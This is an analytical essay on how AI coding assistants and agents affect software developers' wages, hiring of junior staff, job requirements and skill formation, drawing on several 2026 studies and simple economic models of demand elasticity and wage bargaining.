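In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish three effects of AI on tasks. Simplification lowers the skill a task takes, as when an assistant's help lets a product manager repair a small program herself. Augmentation makes people faster at a task regardless of their skill, as when an assistant fills in code that a developer was about to type. Automation hands the task to a machine.

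Simplification helps people in proportion to what they lack. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, a worker whose skill falls short of what a task requires has her productivity multiplied by

exp(−0.044 × d²),

where d is the shortfall on a scale from 1 to 7. Somebody three points short is about 33 percent less productive than she would be if the task did not exceed her skill. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, her output rises by about 25 percent. Somebody one point short gains 4.5 percent, and somebody who already met the requirement gains nothing. She now has more competitors, though.

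Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the work histories of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. They then had language models rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each of 19,530 tasks. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the long-run results are:

| | Average wages | Ratio of high to low wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If everyone uses AI at no cost | +27.6% | −24% |
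| If adopting AI is costly | +0.3% | −15% |

The second column compares the 90th percentile wage with the 10th percentile wage. The percentages compare the economy with AI, after workers have changed jobs and skills, to the economy without it, so they are not yearly growth rates.

Acting alone, augmentation would raise average wages by 22 percent and automation by 8 percent, while simplification would lower them by 3 percent. Simplification makes people more productive immediately, but it leaves fewer tasks slightly beyond their ability, which are the ones they learn from in the model. Wages become more equal because of simplification, and inequality would rise slightly without it.

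The outlook for developers is worse than the 27.6 percent average suggests. The gains are largest for low-paid workers and close to zero for the very highest-paid. Althoff and Reichardt rank computer and mathematical occupations 19th of 22 occupational groups by growth in total pay. That group is much broader than software developers, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

Most of the average gain disappears once the output lost to adopting AI is counted. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that the necessary time, training and reorganisation would take up about a quarter of a worker's output, and somewhat more for people who learn slowly. A firm adopts AI for a worker only if the benefit exceeds this loss. They based the estimate on surveys from 2024, when far fewer people had used the tools at work. Developers were among the early users and probably lose less output to adoption in late 2026,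 so the 0.3 percent figure is a poor forecast for them.

Althoff and Reichardt also disagree somewhat with Autor and Thompson about what drives relative pay. In Autor and Thompson's main mechanism, automation lowers a job's skill requirement indirectly, by removing its hardest tasks. Althoff and Reichardt include this mechanism but find that it has little effect. In their results, AI matters much more when it makes the remaining tasks easier for people. If they are right, developers' relative pay depends less on whether agents write the code than on whether an untrained person with an agent can specify and judge it.

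They use US job advertisements as evidence that this simplification is already under way. In the occupations they expected AI to simplify most, advertised expertise showed no unusual trend before 2022 and then fell. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but many other things in the labour market also changed after 2022.

The results also depend on language models' estimates of what AI can do. In the middle scenario, AI can automate 22.4 percent of tasks, and its actual coding capabilities may already exceed that. The economic model also has no unemployment, because people whose jobs shrink can always move to another occupation, though at a cost. It therefore leaves out the main fear of a developer who has just lost her job, which is not finding another.

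### How much more software people want

Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, so higher productivity never makes workers redundant just because customers don't want any more of what they produce. They concede that accounting clerks may be an exception. Those jobs may have disappeared because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because few people could do the harder work that remained.

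The importance of this assumption is easy to see with a little algebra. Let each developer produce g times as much finished software in an hour. A unit of software then takes 1/g as much labour. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 1/g of its old level. Demand elasticity, e, measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant e, people buy g^e times as much software. The labour needed is the amount of software times the labour in each unit, so it changes by a factor of

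g^e × (1/g) = g^(e − 1).

If g = 1.3, a 30 percent rise in productivity, and e = 0.5, the factor is 1.3^(−0.5), or about 0.88, so firms need 12 percent less labour. With the same productivity gain but e = 1.5, the factor is 1.3^0.5, or about 1.14, so they need 14 percent more. At e = 1, the extra sales exactly offset the labour saved.

The formula requires a measure of finished software, and it gives absurd answers if one puts in lines of code instead. The figures for the heaviest adopters in the study by Demirer and colleagues show the difference:

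| Measure used for g | Labour needed if e = 0.5 | Labour needed if e = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases (g = 1.3) | −12% | +14% |
| Lines of code (g = 17.3) | −76% | +316% |

Releases are closer to what customers get, and using them as the measure makes the plausible changes in employment much smaller. But they are imperfect too, since one release may contain far more than another.

Another weak assumption is that the price falls by as much as the labour needed, since a software company also pays for computing, sales and offices. If developers' pay is half of its costs, a 30 percent rise in their productivity lowers the price by only about 12 percent. With e = 1.5, purchases then grow by about 20 percent, and the company still needs nearly 8 percent fewer developer hours. The price also falls by less if the company keeps part of the saving as profit. Elasticity therefore has to be well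 above 1 before cheaper coding creates jobs for developers.

Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *Why hasn’t AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026), from TPRI, a research group at Boston University, makes this kind of argument. The United States has added more than 400,000 software developers since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Output per developer has risen, and total output has risen faster. TPRI (2026) argues in its longer report that automation increases demand for software by lowering prices, improving quality and making new products possible.

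The job figures are good evidence that AI had not yet shrunk the occupation, but weaker evidence about elasticity. Total output is output per developer multiplied by the number of developers, so it grows faster than output per developer whenever employment grows, whatever the cause. Firms might have wanted more software for reasons unrelated to its price, such as the rush to build AI products. Estimating e requires knowing how much more software people bought because it had become cheaper.

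Fortune (2026) argues the opposite, that much of the demand for some kinds of office work may already have been met. Cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even while the accounting industry grew. Demirer and colleagues found flat use of new apps, which suggests the same for at least part of the software market. But many apps were already free, so cheaper coding could hardly lower their price. Demand for software that a company commissions for its own warehouse may respond quite differently.

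More software also doesn't necessarily mean more developers. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, the technology consultant Schmidt (2026) predicts that restaurant owners, coaches and teachers will build much of the new software themselves. This is a practitioner's opinion with little data behind it, but it exposes a gap in the formula, which counts all the labour that goes into software regardless of who supplies it. If the work becomes simple enough for a restaurant owner to build her own booking system, demand for software can be very elastic while demand for developers is not.

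The formula also gives only the amount of labour firms want at existing pay, not how pay will adjust. If firms want 14 percent more labour and becoming a developer still takes years, they will have to compete for developers, and pay will rise. If agents have shortened the training to a few months, newcomers can fill the vacancies and pay may hardly move. The effect on pay therefore depends on both how demand responds and how hard the remaining work is to learn.

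### How the employer and the worker split the gain

In Autor and Thompson's model and in Althoff and Reichardt's, firms compete for workers until each worker is paid the value her work adds. Many developers are not in such a market. For example, a developer who knows her firm's old billing code is worth more to that firm than to any other, and neither model determines how much of that extra value she receives in pay.

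Bargaining theory offers a simple rule:

w = b + s(v − b).

Here w is the worker's wage, b is her outside option, v is her value to the firm over its next-best alternative, and s is the share of the gap between v and b that she wins. If s is 0, she gets only enough to keep her from leaving, and if s is 1, she gets all of v.

A worker's v is her value to the firm over its best alternative, which is different from her productivity. Suppose a developer's work brings in $400,000 a year before her own pay. If she left, the firm could hire a replacement and keep $150,000 after paying him. Her v is therefore $250,000, the most the firm could pay her before it would do better without her. A better coding agent can raise what she brings in, but it can also raise what the firm would keep from a replacement using the same agent, so v may not rise.

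The following examples are invented, in thousands of dollars a year, and s is 0.4 in each:

| | Her work brings in | The firm's next-best alternative | v | b | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before agents | 400 | 150 | 250 | 150 | 190 |
| With agents, hard to replace | 450 | 170 | 280 | 120 | 184 |
| With agents, easy to replace | 450 | 270 | 180 | 120 | 144 |

Before agents, the gap between v and b is 100. She gets 40 of it on top of her outside option of 150, so her pay is 190.

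In the next row, the agent raises her value to her firm, v, to 280. Other firms have cut back on hiring, so the best job she could get elsewhere pays 120. Her wage is 120 + 0.4 × 160, or 184, which is 6 less than before even though she is worth 30 more to her employer.

The change in the wage is s times the change in v plus (1 − s) times the change in b. With s at 0.4, every extra dollar of value to the firm raises her pay by 40 cents, and every dollar lost from her outside option lowers it by 60 cents. The pay of developers with a small share therefore depends more on what other employers offer than on how useful they are to their own. She would need a share of about 44 percent, instead of 40, to keep her wage at 190. A union can try to win a larger share.

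In the last row she still brings in 450, but a less experienced person with an agent could do most of her work. That lowers v to 180 and her wage to 144, almost a quarter less than before agents. The deskilling of her job has reduced her bargaining power, even though she has kept all her skills and the firm earns more from her work than it used to.

An AI agent might make a developer easier to replace at her own firm without lowering the general skill of programming. If the agent can explain the firm's old billing code to a newcomer in an afternoon, the firm depends less on the developer who spent years with that code, but her job prospects elsewhere stay the same.

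Agents can also improve a developer's outside option. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) is about developers working in programming languages they do not know. One component in an unfamiliar language can limit the value of a whole project, and an agent that handles it makes new projects feasible. A developer who knows only one language may therefore be able to apply for jobs that use another, which raises b. But people who know the other language can now apply for her job too, which lowers v, so the net effect on her pay could be positive or negative.

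The formula leaves b, v and s unexplained, so it can describe almost any wage after the fact. It is useful only if one can measure at least two of them separately. Firms also don't recalculate salaries whenever a new model comes out. They rarely cut the pay of current employees, so a weaker bargaining position for developers would probably show up first in smaller raises and lower offers to new staff. A good outside offer helps a developer only if the employer believes the developer might take it.

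### What data would tell the explanations apart

Comparing changes in pay and employment gives a first indication of why pay changed. The two tend to move in opposite directions when the number of people who can do a job changes, as they did for the clerks, and in the same direction when demand for what the job produces changes. A change in outside options can alter pay while employment stays much the same.

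| Main change | Pay | Employment | What else one would expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining work is easier | Down | Up | Firms hire developers from other backgrounds |
| Remaining work is harder | Up | Down or flat | Firms ask for more experience |
| Software sales grow less than productivity | Down | Down | Prices fall but purchases rise only a little |
| Software sales grow more than productivity | Up | Up | Prices fall and purchases rise a lot |
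| Outside offers get worse | Down | Little change | People gain less by changing jobs |

Several of these can happen at once. If the work gets easier while demand for software stays weak, newcomers push employment up and weak demand pushes it down, so employment might hardly change while pay falls. This looks just like a loss of bargaining power, and telling the two apart would require knowing who is getting the jobs and what they did before.

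Average pay can also mislead. If firms stop hiring juniors, the average developer becomes more experienced and average pay rises, even if no individual gets a raise. To find out what has happened to developers' pay, researchers need payroll records that follow the same people over time, and they need to compare new hires with earlier hires of similar experience. Layoffs are not a reliable sign either. Thompson expects that firms needing fewer but more expert people can often leave posts empty when somebody quits.

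Suppose two firms in the same city employ equally skilled developers, and agents raise profits much more at one of them. In a fully competitive market, both firms pay the going rate, so their developers should earn about the same. If developers and firms bargain over pay, and agents have not made the developers easier to replace, those at the more profitable firm should get a bigger raise. Researchers could test this by linking payroll data to each firm's use of agents and its finished output, as long as they also checked whether the more profitable firm had started hiring better developers.

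## Whether the job now requires less training and fewer credentials

Firms' hiring so far has mostly been consistent with AI leaving developers with harder work, even though people who cannot program are now building working software. Both can be true because a teacher who gets a language model to build her an app only has to satisfy herself, while a job applicant has to convince an employer to trust her with software that other people depend on.

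### What it takes to make a working program

Programming without reading the code is usually called "vibe coding", a term coined in February 2025 by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in defining the practice by whether the person understands the code. A vibe coder runs the program and checks whether it does what she wanted. Somebody who reviews, tests and understands everything a model wrote is not vibe coding, even if she typed none of it. Lovable, Bolt.new and Replit let people vibe code in a web browser.

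*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with a background in educational management and none in software. She took Google's online AI course, wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google AI Studio build it, and then tested it and got the bugs fixed. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with a working app without needing an expert. She knew what the app had to do because she and her colleagues had the problem at work. One success is weak evidence of how often such attempts work, especially since people seldom write about the apps they abandon.

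For *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) gave 100 university students in Zurich the same three tasks: copying a small web app, adding a feature to one, and building something so arbitrary that they had to describe it piece by piece. The students could write instructions and try out the result, but they never saw the code. A grader who did not know which student had made each app marked its features on a four-step scale from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". The average score was 0.45 out of 1. If the steps are evenly spaced, that is below "meets expectations", which would be 0.67.

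Students who knew more computer science did better (a correlation of 0.39), as did those who wrote better (0.29). When Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlation fell to 0.28 for computer science and to 0.19 for writing, which was no longer statistically significant. Computer science seems to have helped even though the students had no code to read, perhaps because it teaches people to break a problem into parts. All the students had taken an introductory computing course, so complete beginners might do worse.

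Programs also have to keep working when they are changed. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable by having each build four apps, including a shop with promotional codes and limited-edition items, then add a feature, reorganise the code and modify a feature. The researchers used the same prompts throughout and checked the code at every stage against expectations written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system. A real user might have noticed some of these and asked for repairs, and stronger models have come out since.

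Someone who only runs a program will miss some faults. In the online shop, a product manager would see at once if the "change address" button did nothing, but she would probably never notice that it also worked on a stranger's order. Michels and colleagues document security failures in vibe-coded apps that were already in use.

This is also a reason to treat users' reports with caution. In the survey for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers, novices and professionals were about equally likely to complain of AI hallucinations and to abandon code that had become too messy. This doesn't mean they are equally good at programming with AI, since professionals presumably attempt harder programs, and users can't report flaws they haven't noticed.

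The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used an AI model to infer each user's occupation from the transcript and classify whether the user had succeeded. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34 percent for people in software occupations and 29 percent for everyone else.

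Knowing the subject made more difference than being a programmer:

| User's apparent expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Expertise here means knowing the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

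Part of this pattern may be circular, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session that is going badly could make anyone look like a novice. The comparison between occupations also favors non-engineers, since it counts a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses the same as an engineer's change to a payments system. Anthropic did not observe whether anyone later used the code.

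The Zurich students all had the same unfamiliar tasks, while Claude Code's users mostly choose their own. This difference probably explains why computer science mattered in the Zurich study but occupation hardly mattered in the Claude Code study. People who can't program can make up for it by knowing exactly what they need, as long as they stick to their own field and a failure of the program wouldn't be too dangerous.

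### Product staff who submit code

Inside software companies, people who already decide what a product should do are best placed to take over developers' work. According to epilot, which makes software for energy companies, product managers at the software company Superhuman use OpenAI's coding agent Codex to make small changes themselves and need an engineer only for the code review. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, gave Claude Code to more than 1,000 non-engineers, and over 300 of them became weekly users, though that doesn't necessarily mean they use it to change the company's product.

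*When non-devs open PRs*, an engineering manager's account on manager.dev, suggests why companies may keep such changes small. The engineering manager wants to let non-engineers change only the wording, the purely visual parts of the interface and the prompts that the product sends to AI models. At the online shop, a product manager could rename the "change address" button but not touch the rule about the four o'clock deadline. Two product managers at the engineering manager's company went much further. They read the review comments, improved over time and wrote decent code for both the interface and the systems behind it, but both eventually decided it was not the best use of their time.

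The product staff's ability to code was therefore not the main obstacle. Their pull requests drew many comments, which took up reviewers' time, and answering them could take a product manager away from her own job for an afternoon. For now, product staff compete with developers mainly for changes that are easy to check. This is based largely on one manager's experience, however, and other companies may set wider limits.

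### Hiring at firms that bought Copilot

Simple comparisons between firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't are a poor guide to whether AI has changed whom firms hire. Early adopters of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, were already larger than other firms, had more technical staff and had hired heavily in 2021. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how misleading such comparisons can be. After ChatGPT came out, technical hiring fell by about 10 percent at eventual adopters relative to other firms, while their technical headcount rose by about 7 percent, so the same firms could be used to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

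Raymond and Dillon got around the problem by using the dates of companies' contract reviews with GitHub. Developers at a large company can't install a coding assistant on their own. Lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve it, and they are easiest to assemble when the supplier's contract is already due for review. The 5,414 multinationals in the study were all GitHub customers before Copilot's business version went on sale in January 2023, and GitHub had already scheduled their next reviews. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had a convenient chance to buy Copilot much sooner than one with a review the following winter, for reasons that had little to do with its hiring plans.

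The study linked GitHub's licence records to employment histories from Revelio Labs, which draws mostly on LinkedIn profiles. The firms in the sample employ about 38 percent of the US programming workforce. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, although the results are unlikely to make Copilot more appealing to people starting a career.

Twelve months after a review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Most firms would have made the same decision about Copilot with or without the review, so its effect on the ones that did respond must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it by dividing one effect by the other. With quarterly figures, measured in logarithms, the calculation is

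effect of adopting = (effect of review on hiring) / (effect of review on adoption) = −0.073 / 0.215 ≈ −0.34.

Since e^(−0.34) is about 0.71, adopting Copilot reduced quarterly hiring by about 29 percent. A firm that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would hire 39. Converted in the same way, the estimates for particular groups are:

| Quarterly hires at firms that adopted because of the review | Estimated change | 95% interval |
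| --- | --- | --- |
| All technical staff | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

"Junior" covers interns, trainees and early-career staff, who in software engineering were on average 4.8 years past their bachelor's degree. The intervals are very wide, and even the one for junior engineers just includes zero. But before scaling, the review reduced junior hiring by about 10 percent, and that effect is statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is much better established than the 40 percent estimate.

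Departures did not rise detectably, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12 percent. Firms advertised fewer jobs, and their advertisements stayed up no longer than before, which suggests that they were not struggling to find people with rare AI skills. Total technical headcount hardly moved. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent fall in hiring meant one or two fewer hires a month. Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant effect on employment is thus compatible with newcomers having a harder time getting hired.

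The effect on junior hiring varied with how much coding a role involved. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read old job descriptions and estimate how much of each role consisted of tasks that Copilot could help with. The figure was 47 percent for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for QA engineers. Cybersecurity, infrastructure, systems and design engineers did less coding. The estimated effect of Copilot adoption on junior hiring was negative in all four coding-heavy roles and positive in the other four. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon calculate that adoption lowered this to 52 percent. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern.

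Firms hired fewer junior engineers, and probably fewer junior testers too. This does not seem to match the case of Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, whose work became easier and whose numbers grew. If Copilot had made software engineering a job testers could do, firms should have hired more people with less training. Raymond and Dillon's explanation is that junior jobs consist largely of separate coding tasks that somebody can specify, hand over and check, while experienced engineers' coding is mixed up with designing systems and taking responsibility for them. An experienced engineer with Copilot can also do a small task herself in the time it would take to explain it to a junior.

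### The bar for experienced engineers

Firms hired roughly as many experienced software engineers after a review as before it. Three to four quarters later, however, the new hires had 1.3 more years of potential experience, counted from their bachelor's degrees, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Hires from outside the company fell by about 13 percent, while internal moves did not change significantly. Someone who already knows the firm's systems may be better at judging code written by an assistant.

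These figures are the effects of the review, not scaled up for the share of firms that adopted Copilot because of it, and they look too big. That share was only about a fifth. If those firms accounted for the whole 1.3 years, their new hires would have had over six years more experience than the previous average of 8.7 years. The margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 years, and the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range. About half of the employment records that Raymond and Dillon used to describe the workforce also lacked degree dates.

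Even a small rise fits poorly with the simplest account of deskilling, in which the tool lets a firm hire cheaper people for the same job. Among junior software engineers, for whom that account is most plausible, there was no detectable change in education or experience. The firms hired fewer juniors of much the same kind, rather than replacing computer science graduates with people who had taught themselves to prompt a model.

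Firms did not clearly send the work abroad either. An assistant could make engineers in India more attractive to a foreign employer by explaining unfamiliar systems and easing communication with headquarters. It could also replace them, if firms send abroad the work that is easiest to specify. Four quarters after a review, technical hiring was about 6 percent lower in India and 3 percent lower in firms' home countries. The plausible range for the Indian estimate runs from a fall of a third to a rise of a third, so it is not evidence of a shift in either direction.

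These findings cover an early generation of tools, because the data end in June 2025, before coding agents spread through large companies. Anthropic released the business version of Claude Code that August, and Cursor followed in October. Agents could also reduce hiring of more experienced engineers, or firms may need more people to check the output. Raymond and Dillon's results cannot show which will happen, but their method could, because software companies sell newer tools through the same kind of scheduled reviews.

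### What employers ask for in advertisements

Job advertisements show the qualifications employers want, though employers may hire people who lack them. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) used data from Lightcast, which collects nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. It classed software vacancies requiring three years' experience or less as junior and those requiring four or more as senior. In the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, junior vacancies fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. The fall was about 20 percent at the largest firms and 13 percent at the rest.

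The average experience that employers asked for rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. This could have happened because firms advertised more senior titles, such as "lead software engineer", or because they asked for more under the same titles. The average is

E = Σ sᵢeᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of advertisements with job title i and eᵢ is the average number of years they ask for. Westby and colleagues first kept the old mix of titles and put in the new requirements, which raised the average by 0.35 years. Then they kept the old requirements and put in the new mix, which raised it by only 0.01. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from employers asking for more under the same title.

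The average experience requirement rose by only four months, but the share of software advertisements open to people with three years of experience or less fell from 20.2 percent in October 2022 to 14.5 percent a year later. The share also fell, from 21.7 to 14.7 percent, in a narrower sample of employers that advertised the same titles in the same cities before and after ChatGPT came out, so a change in which companies were advertising cannot explain the drop.

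Some employers may have stopped stating an experience requirement instead of raising it. Advertisements that mentioned no experience grew from 30.2 to 34.6 percent of the total, and the main estimate excludes these advertisements. Westby and colleagues got similar results when they predicted the missing requirements from the rest of each advertisement, which gives some reassurance that the exclusion did not distort the estimate.

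Learning to build AI systems did not protect newcomers. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior vacancies that asked for skills such as machine learning fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or by 46 percent (the paper misstates this as 86 percent), while senior vacancies of that kind fell by only 9 percent. Westby and colleagues also report that the remaining junior jobs put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail. This finding is less reliable because they measured it by comparing demand for each skill with a projection of the previous year's trend. For communication, the projection had reached zero, so any demand at all would have looked like an increase.

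### How much of this is AI

Software hiring would have fallen after 2022 even without AI. In Raymond and Dillon's data, it began to fall in March 2022, ten months before firms could buy the business version of Copilot. The US central bank was raising interest rates at the time, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Even at firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring dropped from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of staff between January 2022 and December 2024. US tax rules for software research also changed in those years.

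Across the whole sample, average technical hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. That is also a fall of 29 percent, by coincidence the same figure as the estimated effect of adopting Copilot. How much of it Copilot caused depends on which firms the estimates apply to:

| Assumption | Copilot's share of the fall |
| --- | --- |
| Every firm responded as the average firm did to a contract review | 10% |
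| Copilot reduced hiring only at firms that adopted because of the review | 19% |
| Copilot reduced hiring equally at all firms that adopted it | 51% |

The last assumption is strong, because firms that rushed to buy Copilot may have had more new projects to staff than firms that waited for a review. So something else caused at least about half of the slump, and quite possibly four-fifths or more. The calculation also ignores people other employers hired instead.

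Interest rates are a poor explanation for the effect of the review, because they rose at the same time for firms with early and late reviews. A more serious possibility is that contract reviews coincide with annual budgets. Raymond and Dillon checked this by pretending that each review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no effect on hiring. But that check could follow firms for only two quarters, and most of the real fall in hiring came in the third and fourth. Stronger evidence against the budget explanation is that the same firms did not cut their hiring of accountants or detectably cut their hiring of experienced engineers, whereas a budget freeze would probably have reduced hiring of both.

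The advertisements are more open to other explanations. When jobs are scarce, an employer can ask for five years' experience and still get many applications, even if the work has not changed. Earlier research by Modestino, a co-author of the study, showed that employers raise their requirements in weak labour markets and relax them when workers become scarce. As technology companies stopped hiring, a firm that would once have accepted a recent graduate could wait for a better candidate.

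The timing also fits a weak market fairly well. Westby and colleagues' comparison of industries found that junior software vacancies began to fall relative to senior ones in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Their month-by-month estimates show a sharper break almost immediately after the release. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, hiring began to fall only about five months after a review. Few companies can have reorganised their software teams around ChatGPT by Christmas 2022, though some may have cut junior vacancies because they expected to do so later.

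Westby and colleagues answer the objection by comparing software developers with other occupations. AI could do less of mechanical engineers' work, and junior vacancies for them showed no similar break. That rules out a slump in junior hiring everywhere, but not one confined to the technology industry. Other computing jobs are a better comparison. Junior vacancies for those jobs also fell relative to senior ones, by about 14 percent, and those for software developers fell a further 11 to 13 percent. Together these figures imply that junior developer vacancies fell by about a quarter relative to senior ones. The main estimate is only 14 to 15 percent, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison.

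The extra fall among developers is some evidence that AI was a cause, since language models were especially good at code. But other computing jobs use AI as well, and software may have had a worse slump for ordinary reasons. On balance, coding assistants probably did reduce junior hiring at large firms, as Raymond and Dillon found, but the higher requirements in the 2023 advertisements could easily be due more to the weak market. If employers kept asking for the extra experience once developers were scarce again, a change in the work would become the better explanation for those requirements.

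Employers' stated requirements are an imperfect measure of deskilling. A firm may ask for ten years' experience to reduce the number of applicants for a job that someone with two could do. Raymond and Dillon have better evidence because they observe whom firms hired, but even a highly qualified recruit may be doing easier work than her predecessor. Payroll records of young workers are a better measure of how many of them lost jobs, but they do not show whether the jobs had become harder.

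### Degrees, courses and hiring tests

Employers do not seem to have dropped degree requirements in response to AI. In Westby and colleagues' data, 53.1 percent of software job advertisements asked for at least a bachelor's degree in October 2021, 55.1 percent in October 2022 and 54.3 percent in October 2023. About 42 percent mentioned no education requirement throughout the period. These figures predate coding agents, but they suggest that employers raised their experience requirements and left education requirements largely unchanged.

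That is bad news for people who train through a bootcamp, a short intensive programming course, and only slightly better for computer science graduates. Bootcamps teach people to write ordinary code quickly, which is the part of a junior's job that an AI assistant does well. A degree also teaches more general ways of thinking about programs, which helped the students in Zurich. Neither provides three years of experience in a company. Dash doubts that a new programming language or professional certificate will help people who write standard business software, since an AI system can produce that kind of code in any language.

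Westby and colleagues worry that students will avoid computer science degrees because they expect a hard start to their careers, and that firms will then run short of experienced developers. Those who still enrolled would have fewer competitors for senior jobs, but they would benefit only if they could first get junior ones.

The traditional hiring test, in which an applicant writes a short program alone, measures a skill that a model can now supply. A test of computer science understanding would be a limited substitute. In the Zurich experiment, students' scores on such a test accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in the quality of their apps, and adding their writing scores raised this to 21 percent. Employers would probably learn more from a trial task in which the applicant directs an agent and then has to find what is wrong with its work.

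In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who said that the market had begun to demand critical judgment. The sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts. But if these developers are right, employers now want beginners to have an ability that people used to develop by writing simple code in their first years on the job.

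## Whether developers lose or fail to gain skill when they delegate coding

Code reviewers often catch mistakes similar to ones they have made themselves. For example, a reviewer might notice that a customer could redirect a stranger's parcel because she once wrote a page that looked up orders by number without checking who had placed them. She spent an afternoon finding out why a tester could see other people's purchases, and has looked for that missing check ever since. A junior developer who has an agent write the code doesn't make the mistake, and if the agent also repairs whatever breaks, the junior doesn't trace the cause either.

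Kapur's research on "productive failure" found that people who first struggle with a problem and fail understand it better afterwards than people who get the solution first. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) relate this finding to delegated coding. Reviewing an agent's code also gives developers practice, but mostly with solutions that work. One student told Yu and Moon, "I've only seen the good examples".

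Delegating coding to AI may keep junior developers from learning skills such as debugging, and it may also cause experienced developers to lose skills they already have. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

### A trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half the programmers had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. Then, without AI, they all took a 14-question quiz on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

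The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper reports this as 17 percent, while Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 and 67 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The result does not suit the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen did the research as a fellow.

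AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Programmers working without AI ran into more errors, which probably explains much of the gap in scores. Their median was three errors, compared with one for AI users. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio starts and waits for tasks, which the quiz also tested. The groups' scores differed most on the debugging questions.

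Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
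| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who had AI do their debugging scored worst and were the slowest. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use AI. Someone who already understands concurrent programming may be more likely to ask a good conceptual question, and would do better on the quiz anyway.

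Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so delegation may also stop experienced developers from learning new tools.

### Objections and newer experiments

The software engineer Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that many of the AI users retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it. He says that without the retypers, the AI users were 25 percent faster. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI saves no time, but it doesn't affect the finding about learning, because the retypers scored no better on the quiz than the people who pasted.

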